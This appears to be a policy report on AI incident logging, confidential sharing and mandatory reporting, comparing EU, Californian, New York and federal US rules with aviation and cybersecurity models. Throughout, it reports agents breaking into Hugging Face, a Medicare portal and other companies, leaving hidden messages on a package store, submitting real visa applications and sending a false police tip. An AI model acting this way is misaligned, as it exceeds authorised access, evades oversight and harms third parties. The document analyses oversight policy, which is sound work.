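The EU's AI Act requires some logging in systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in its Annex III, such as assessing whether someone is creditworthy, and AI in products already subject to the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. *Article 12*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result.

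activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires providers, the Act's term for developers that put a system on the market or into service, to keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change these periods, and banks keep their logs under financial rules instead. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, which matters for the hospital with the note-drafting assistant because its vendor may hold most of the useful ones.

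These duties fall well short of a full audit trail. None of the three articles requires a record of approvals and waivers. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that Article 12 does not prescribe cryptographic protection, and Zhao adds that it does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. The duties probably would not cover an internal test such as OpenAI's, because they depend on a system's intended use or on the product that contains it.

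The duties do not apply yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted less than four weeks earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems in Annex I products have until 2 August 2028. According to the regulation, late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also allows the AI Office, the EU's central AI supervisor, to order companies it supervises to retain data and documents, but an order can preserve only what a company has recorded and not yet deleted.

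Two of the missing standards concern logging. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, provides the technical foundation, while a European one, prEN 18229-1, ties it to the AI Act. Once the EU formally lists a European standard of this kind, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Neither standard was finished in September 2026. Zhao reports that the international one had been at its final-draft stage since 28 August and that the European one was awaiting approval. In October, the EU listed its first standard for high-risk systems, but it covered quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

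An earlier draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), indicates the likely content. It groups the events that should trigger a log entry by source: normal operation (such as errors and user requests), automated monitoring (such as signs of an attack) and human oversight. It also separates required from recommended information and covers access by third parties. According to its introduction, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, which weakens the idea that a company can make all its logging decisions before release.

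### Privacy, cost, secrecy and surveillance

An audit trail detailed enough to explain a harm is also a detailed record of the people involved. Customers tell a mortgage assistant about their debts, divorces and illnesses. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. Supporters of audit trails usually answer with three safeguards.

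Tiered access lets most auditors see only times, versions and settings, while a few people can read the full conversations. Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting hashes and redacted summaries in the main trail, with pointers to fuller logs under stricter control, and recording every access. But the company under investigation normally decides who can read the full conversations, as OpenAI did when METR and Redwood Research studied its agents.

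Pseudonyms, which replace names with codes, help against casual browsing, but a conversation that mentions an employer, a salary and a street may still identify the customer. The bank must also keep a key linking codes to names if it wants to warn customers who received bad advice, and anyone who obtains the key can identify them. Hashing is weak protection for short items such as an eight-digit account number, which has only 100 million possible values. An ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes and look for a match.

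Retention limits reduce the damage from a leak but can destroy evidence before anyone knows it matters. OpenAI's logs of its agents' earlier activity on Hugging Face were 52 days old when it first contacted the company on 17 July, so a 30-day limit would already have erased them. A six-month limit would have been long enough in that case, but might not be for a mortgage that goes wrong after two years. *aiAuthZ* offers a partial solution. It erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the chain can still be verified. Investigators could then prove that the system had made a decision and what the outcome was, but could no longer read the exchange that led to it.

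Storage is a weaker objection, at least for text. If the bank's assistant held 100,000 conversations a day at 10 kilobytes each, six months of records would take up about 180 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Using the records is harder than storing them. The draft international standard warns that logging adds complexity and can slow a system down, and Ojewale and colleagues expect busy systems to produce millions of records that people can search only with automated tools. Those tools also make mistakes, as METR and Redwood Research found when they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts.

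Companies also worry about trade secrets, since a full trail describes their data and methods. Ojewale and colleagues propose that a vendor publish a signed reference to each record, with a few harmless details such as the model version and a hash. The hospital could then confirm that a record exists and is unchanged, but could not read it. If the fault lay in the vendor's training data, the hospital would still need the vendor's cooperation or a court order to read the records.

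Managers can also use the same records to monitor employees. The hospital needs to know how often doctors accepted the assistant's drafts unedited, and a manager could use those figures to rank the doctors. Ojewale and colleagues warn against this and want access to be proportionate and open to audit. Under Article 26, employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, but this does not restrict how managers use the logs. A hospital could use pseudonyms for routine work and real names only for approvals and waivers, where it needs to know who decided. The people who sign would still have a reason to be guarded, and if they expect an investigator to read every entry, they may discuss their doubts by phone and record only the approval.

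## The case for confidential sharing between organisations

An audit trail stays inside the company that made it, and the people who sign it may write guardedly. Supporters of confidential sharing think these two problems matter more than gaps in the record. They believe that one company usually sees a failure first and the next company repeats it, and that the people who understand it best will describe it candidly only if nobody will use what they say against them.

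Advocates of confidential sharing usually cite an example from aviation. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood which altitude their clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread a similar clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

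Matias and Zhang (2026) describe a similar case in AI in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that year, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A single public account apparently showed them what to look for. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, likewise holds that a failure at one organisation often remains unknown to others until it recurs. Its experts ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among the field's priorities. This is expert judgement, and nobody has counted how often AI companies repeat each other's failures.

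Candour matters most for near misses, because outsiders rarely hear of an event that harmed no one. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1 percent did major harm. They also cite a survey in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, though their actual behaviour may differ.

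### What ten companies can learn from each other

Suppose ten banks use mortgage assistants, and each bank has a 10 percent chance in any year of meeting one particular rare failure, such as an assistant that recommends a withdrawn product. Each bank has a 0.9 chance of getting through the year without it. If the banks' chances are independent, the probability that all ten escape is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The probability that at least one bank meets the failure is therefore:

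1 - 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

A bank on its own would see its first case after ten years, on average. The ten banks sharing reports would see one after about a year and a half, and most of them could then fix the fault before it affected their own customers. In any given year, there is a 26 percent chance that two or more banks experience the failure, and sharing could prevent some of those repeats.

Independence, meaning that one bank's failure doesn't change the chance of another's, is doubtful if all ten bought the same model. In the extreme case, the banks fail only when a faulty update reaches all of them on the same morning. The chance that at least one fails is then only 10 percent, but all ten fail together, so a warning from any of them comes too late. If the failures have nothing in common, a warning arrives in time but may be useless to the other banks. Sharing therefore helps most when companies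 have the same weakness but meet it at different times, as the two airlines did.

The calculation also assumes that a bank that experiences the failure notices it and tells the others. If that happens only half the time, each bank has a 5 percent chance of warning the others in a given year, and the chance of at least one warning falls from 65 to 40 percent.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

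The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA soon handed the programme to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is the model most advocates of AI incident sharing have in mind.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant who sees something go wrong fills in a form for NASA. The form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts first check the report for hazards that need immediate action. They may phone the reporter to clear up a detail, which they could not do if the report were anonymous. They then stamp the strip with the date and return it as proof that the person filed a report, without keeping a copy of the strip. They also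 remove or generalise other details that could identify someone, such as the airline or the exact date.

If a report points to a current hazard, such as a confusing runway marking, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, but it cannot order a repair. NASA also publishes lessons in a monthly newsletter and adds many of the reports, without names, to a database that anyone can search.

Reporters get two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use a report, or anything it learns from one, to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for someone who filed a report within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not reveal a lack of competence, and was the person's first in five years. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the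 authorities with the names attached.

Wei and Heim call ASRS the gold standard for voluntary reporting. It has received more than two million reports and revealed hazards that no other source had. They credit its success to NASA's independence, the limits on punishment, and the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. ASRS is one of many channels, as the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. NASA does not verify every account, and because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure how common a hazard is.

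The FAA's model failed when the US railroad regulator copied it. Like the FAA, the regulator asked NASA to run the system, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details of their models, and the industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other programmes.

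The waiver also gives pilots a personal reason to report, because it can protect their licences, whereas engineers at AI companies have no licence to lose and fear their employer more than the government. Most proposals for AI ask companies to report, and staff may soften an account before the company submits it. A closer copy of ASRS would let individual engineers report to an outside body and would stop their employers from punishing them for it.

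### How accident investigation differs

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes whether or not anyone volunteers a report. Its investigators collect the wreckage and flight recorders, interview witnesses, and publish a report that identifies the airline and aircraft and states a probable cause. The NTSB spends a year or more establishing the facts of one harmful event, whereas the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) gathers many short, unverified accounts of events that mostly did no harm.

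Like NASA, the NTSB cannot fine anyone. Manufacturers and airlines may take part in its investigations, and Wei and Heim note that these companies have a reason to, because participants learn what happened before others do. AI has no equivalent body. METR and Redwood Research could study the July 2026 incident only at OpenAI's invitation.

### The cybersecurity model

Companies already exchange warnings about cyberattacks with their competitors. In the United States, they often use an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership body for one industry. If criminals attack one bank, its security staff send the centre the attackers' network addresses and a description of the method. The centre's analysts check the information, remove the bank's name if the bank wishes, and warn the other members, who can block the same addresses within hours.

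Members need to know how far they may pass a warning on. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that the sender attaches:

| Label | Who may read the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it |
| Amber + Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| Amber | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need it |
| Green | The wider community, but not the public |
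| Clear | Anyone |

The labels have no legal force of their own. A member that ignores them risks losing the other members' trust and its place on the mailing list.

People report software flaws through a separate procedure called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, the two agree on a deadline (90 days is common), and the finder publishes the details once the maker has released a fix or the deadline has passed. OpenAI took the first step in July when it told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's package store. The procedure works because the maker can usually repair the product. Wei and Heim point out that a fault in an AI model's behaviour may be harder to fix. If a model tends to look for ways around its restrictions, its developer may still have no fix after 90 days and be able to release only a warning.

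US companies have also relied on a 2015 law that shields them from some lawsuits, and from competition law, when they share technical information about cyber threats. Congress has recently extended it for short periods. One extension ran to 30 January 2026, and FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that the House had included another, to 30 September, in a spending package. Companies would struggle to plan a lasting exchange around protection that may lapse within months. The law would also be a poor fit for many AI failures, such as bad mortgage advice, because they are not cyber threats.

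### What exists for AI

The bodies that collect reports about AI differ widely in what they receive and whom they allow to read it.

| Body | What it receives | From whom | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models | Member companies | Member companies |
| AI-ISAC (planned) | Threats to the security of AI systems | Critical industries and government | Not settled |
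| US coordination group | Software flaws discovered by AI | AI developers and essential services | Participants |
| AI Incident Database | Published accounts of harm or near harm | Anyone, subject to editors' approval | Anyone |
| OECD monitor | News articles | Software that searches news sites | Anyone |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share the kinds of information listed in the table. It does not publish what they exchange, so outsiders cannot tell how often they use the agreement or whether it has prevented anything. Gekker and colleagues credit the Forum with some coordination among leading developers but see gaps in its membership, its depth on security and its arrangements for day-to-day sharing. A company such as Hugging Face would need a channel that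 was not limited to frontier developers.

In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the Department of Homeland Security and two other bodies to establish a centre for sharing AI threat information (AI-ISAC), according to Cybersecurity Dive. The following February, Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quoted Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describing an "ongoing policy dialogue" with no known completion date. The centre does not appear to have launched by early December. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing centres instead. CISA (2025) had earlier published a playbook for sharing AI security information voluntarily.

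A White House coordination group has gone further, but it has a different purpose. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported in July that the group lets AI developers and providers of essential services share information about software flaws that AI systems find. A hospital might learn through it that its record-keeping software is open to attack, but not that another hospital's AI assistant had led doctors to miss abnormal test results.

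Several more channels are being planned. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an exchange that an alliance including the chipmaker Nvidia announced in August for sharing findings about threats involving AI agents. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international trial of AI incident reporting, modelled on aviation. Participating countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Wong wants the trial to include near misses that existing rules may not require anyone to report, and noted that businesses and governments that use AI also see such events.

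### Databases built from news

The two public databases in the table contain little that was not already public. People submit articles, research papers and official findings to the AI Incident Database, and volunteer and staff editors decide what to accept and which reports describe the same event. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used a version with 3,805 reports of 815 incidents. In one of those incidents, a robot at an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent. According to one headline, 54 workers were treated, and according to another, 24 were sent to hospital. The two articles give a rough idea of how many people were hurt, but neither includes the robot's logs or explains why it punctured the can.

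The OECD's monitor finds its articles automatically, and its entry on the July 2026 incident shows how badly that can go wrong. The OECD has also tried to improve what people report. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident. They cover basic facts such as the date and a description, the type and severity of the harm, the people affected, the industry, and the system's data, model and task. If the hospital and the bank both used them, a researcher could search their reports together. But the criteria don't require anyone to report, and a journalist who has never seen inside the system cannot supply many of the details about its data and model.

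News also gives a poor picture of how often things go wrong. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the AI Incident Database's entries on self-driving vehicles with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing them. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Allowing for late news coverage raised it to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

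Abraham and colleagues also used each source separately to sort each month into one of six phases, such as rare occurrence or rapid expansion. The two sources gave the same phase in 15 percent of months, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance. The exact figures need some caution, because the paper counts 85 months in a period that lasts 74 by its own dates. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the database, which includes incidents outside California and was never meant to list every minor collision. Still, anyone who used it to judge whether self-driving cars were becoming safer would have been badly misled. California also collects the miles driven, which are needed to tell whether a rise in incidents means the cars are more dangerous or are just being driven more.

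A news database is still useful for showing that a type of failure has happened. The hospital could search one for other cases involving AI-drafted notes and find out whom to phone. It would need information from the companies themselves to learn what caused a failure, or to learn of near misses that never reached a reporter.

### Competition law, leaks, free-riders and closed clubs

Frontier developers that tell each other about dangerous capabilities in unreleased models also reveal how far along those models are, and if they then agree to delay a release, a competition authority may treat the agreement as a cartel. Gekker and colleagues list competition law, liability and existing contracts among the barriers to sharing and want rules that protect reports made in good faith. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports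 a recent US move in the other direction, a new government council for critical industries that lacks the legal protections participants had under the old one. A neutral body could reduce the competition risk by collecting reports from each company separately and passing on only what others need to prevent the same failure, leaving out prices and release dates.

Shared warnings can also leak. A description of how someone made a model give instructions for a weapon is as useful to anyone who wants the instructions as it is to other developers. The risk of a leak grows with the number of members, by the same arithmetic that supports sharing. If each member has a 1 percent chance of leaking a given warning, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with ten members and 63 percent with a hundred. This is a good reason to send dangerous details to very few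 people, but a much weaker reason to withhold the kind of lesson the hospital needs, since hardly anyone could do harm by knowing that doctors were approving drafts unread.

The incentive problem that Brundage and colleagues identified is harder to solve, because a member can read the others' reports without writing any. Gekker and colleagues suggest charging membership fees and requiring members to contribute in return for access. That would stop a company from contributing nothing, but a member could satisfy the rule with trivial reports and keep its worst incident to itself. Only someone who could inspect its records would know, which is one reason others prefer a legal duty to report.

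The people who set up an exchange also decide who belongs to it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that Stan (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026) compares to the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. 李 reported in September, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, that the body would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. Meta and many developers of openly available models were not expected to be covered at first, and some people in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier to competitors. Matias and Zhang want independent reporting that reaches well beyond frontier companies, because people can now run capable agents on models that no large developer monitors.

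The Aviation Safety Reporting System shows that an exchange can protect its reporters and still publish their reports. It can do this because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so an unnamed report could have come from almost any of them. There are perhaps ten frontier AI developers. If one of them had anonymously reported that agents used a package store as a message board, its competitors would probably have guessed the source within a day. An AI exchange would have to remove so much detail from such a report that readers would learn little from it, or keep it from the public.

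## The case for a duty to report to government

Under a confidential exchange, each company still decides whether to report. Supporters of a legal duty argue that companies have the most reason to stay silent about their worst failures, which everyone else most needs to hear about.

Developers have so far mostly decided for themselves when to disclose incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that when one of OpenAI's agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI has since apologised to Australia and admitted that it should have shared early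 findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. Neither company necessarily meant to hide anything.

Some simple arithmetic shows why silence gets more tempting as incidents get worse. Suppose that admitting an incident would cost a company an amount L in lost customers and legal claims. If it stays silent, there is a probability p that the facts come out anyway, and it then pays L plus an extra amount C for having hidden them. On average, silence is cheaper when:

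p(L + C) < L, which is the same as L > pC / (1 - p)

Suppose a hidden incident has a 20 percent chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the company $5 million more than admitting the incident. The company then saves money by admitting incidents that would cost it less than $1.25 million and hiding those that would cost more. A legal duty to report adds a fine to the cost of exposure. A $1 million fine raises the threshold only to $1.5 million, and a $10 million fine raises it to $3.75 million. Raising the chance of exposure to 50 percent has a larger effect, bringing the threshold to $6 million even with the $1 million fine.

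The figures are invented, and many managers obey the law without doing this calculation, but it suggests that a duty to report works mainly by making it harder for a company to stay silent. An engineer who knows that the company is breaking the law has a better reason to speak up than one who knows only that the company is embarrassed, and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, protects some staff who do. The argument is strongest for failures in a company's own tests and weaker for harms that are hard to hide, such as a death in a hospital.

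Other legal routes may not reveal the facts. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US computer crime law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, which is difficult when an agent acted by itself. A government that receives reports can also do things a group of developers cannot, such as warning every hospital in the country or changing the law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence lawmakers lack.

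Calls for AI incident reporting to government predate the incidents of 2026. In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urged the UK government to learn about new kinds of AI harm through incident reports rather than from the news. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argued for reporting on national security grounds. It grouped frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and some life sciences research, and called for a regime with legal force.

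### California and New York

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", a term with four meanings, which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out in full:

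- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

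A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user. A state would probably learn of a disaster on this scale without a report, but it might need one to find out the cause.

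A developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form only has to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more afterwards may amend its report but does not have to.

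Cal OES explains on its reporting portal's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, that voluntary disclosure by developers had not been consistent or sufficient. The office must review developers' reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 1 January 2027 the office must produce an anonymized annual summary. Members of the public can also use the portal, and large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must use it to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

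New York's legislature first passed a tougher version of its law, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. That version defined safety incidents in terms of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's four meanings instead and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

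New York kept a much shorter deadline of 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first. If a developer's staff found convincing evidence of an incident at noon on 1 March and the company confirmed it on 10 March, the New York report would be due by noon on 4 March. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so the company would have until 25 March if it may treat its own confirmation as the discovery.

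Neither deadline starts until someone notices the incident. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic detected this in late September and the police heard in early October. A 72-hour limit, if one had applied, could have shortened only the time between detection and the police hearing, which was the shortest part of the delay.

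Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta say its definition is essentially the same as the others and its deadline is 72 hours.

### The two EU duties

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems on the European market, whatever the size of the company or the model. A provider must report a "serious incident", which is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

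- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of infrastructure. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell both the provider and the authorities.

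Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it will take effect on the same postponed dates as the logging rules, in December 2027 and August 2028.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US states' threshold, falls into this category. Providers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching it since August 2026.

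The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for the Act's requirement to report without "undue delay". The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its limits match Article 73's 2, 10 and 15 days, and it adds a 5-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving a signatory's model, including the theft of its weights or a model copying its own weights out. Signatories must send updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The reports should include a root-cause analysis, which neither state's form requires.

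The extra category has a weak legal basis. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but that the guidance is not binding and the Act's own definition does not mention such breaches. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the July 2026 incident, but it is unclear whether it had to.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55, with the Code |
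|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems, with duties for deployers too | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What triggers a report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | Serious incident | Serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2, 10 or 15 days | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code |
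| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | National market surveillance authority | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What is published | Annual summary without names, from 2027 | Annual summary without names, from 2028 | No routine publication | No routine publication |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers | Set by each member state | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
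| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | In effect from December 2027 or August 2028 | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

### What counts as an incident

Sidhu and colleagues compared the definitions used in laws and public databases and found that they disagree on several basic points.

The biggest disagreement is over whether harm must have occurred. The AI Incident Database accepts near harm, and another public collection, AIAAIC, includes events that could cause harm. The OECD and the AI Act require actual harm. The two state laws mostly do too, with the clause on deception as their only real exception. If thieves stole a frontier model's weights but had not yet used them, the company would not have to tell California or New York until someone got hurt, whereas a signatory of the EU's Code would have five days to report the theft. An official would surely rather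 hear about it while there was still time to prevent the injury.

US and EU rules also differ on which harms must be reported. A recruitment system that unlawfully rejects women could cause a serious incident under EU rules without physically injuring anyone. The same case would not meet any of California's four definitions. If a late follow-up at the hospital with the note-drafting assistant led to a patient's death, Article 73 would require a report within ten days, provided the assistant counted as high-risk. The US state laws would not require a report, because the hospital is not a frontier developer and a bad draft is not a loss of control.

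The state laws cover what happens before release better than Article 73 does. They apply to models that a developer uses only internally, and their forms include questions about such use, while Article 73 covers only systems that have reached the market. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI, recommends that mandatory reporting cover training, evaluation and internal use, and include near misses.

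Incidents are also hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues ask when one incident ends and another begins, and whether harm from one model to many people is a single incident. The answer affects who has to report. Suppose a faulty assistant costs 10,000 borrowers $200,000 each, or $2 billion in total. That is twice the financial threshold in the US state laws, but those laws count only damage from a "single incident", and a lawyer could argue that there were 10,000 small ones. (The laws wouldn't cover these losses anyway, because bad advice is not among the three ways a catastrophe can arise under them.) The AI Act partly addresses this problem by setting a two-day limit for reporting a "widespread infringement", which covers unlawful conduct that harms the collective interests of people in several member states.

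Sidhu and colleagues accept some differences between incident databases. It can be useful for one database to sort an incident by its cause and another by its harm. Differences between legal definitions are a problem, however, because those definitions determine what companies must do. A company that operates in both California and the EU has to check each incident against two lists that barely overlap.

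### The federal position in the United States

No federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes the laws that apply in some cases. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks, and healthcare and finance have their own federal rules. None of these laws may apply to a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test if no data leaked, no consumer was harmed and the discovery would not matter to investors.

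In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance that is much broader than the state laws. The agencies use "super intelligence", or SI, to mean advanced AI, including systems that companies are training and testing now as well as hypothetical machines that outthink humans.

The agencies' ten practices begin with technical controls and organisational readiness. Companies should limit what agents can reach, run drills, score the severity of incidents, and give outsiders a way to report problems. The next practices are to monitor agents and secure the monitors. During an incident, companies should collect and keep evidence and shut down the unwanted activity. They should then verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next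 day agents had found a new way to leave messages. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

Hoefer says the guidance expects tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report. The guidance also provides channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. A report based on this evidence would be far more useful than the short statement California requires, but no company has to produce one.

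A breach of the operator's limits is a control incident even if it harms no one. The agencies define a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. In most other safety work, a near miss is an event that almost caused harm. An airline safety officer would therefore call an agent's harmless escape from a test environment a near miss, but the agencies would call it a control incident. If the agent finds a way out but someone closes it before the agent can escape, that is a control near miss.

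Even the agencies describe control incidents inconsistently. The guidance covers uninstructed actions whether or not they affect anyone outside the company, but NSA's press release (2026) describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", which would leave out an agent that defeated its monitor and did nothing else. The guidance also leaves a common severity scale for future work, so two companies could follow it and still disagree about which incidents are serious enough to report. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers and deployers among the topics for further work.

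The White House has used stronger language. After an incident at Anthropic, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had set up, declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. In the Anthropic incident, a model being tested was told to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. None were processed, and Anthropic reported the episode itself.

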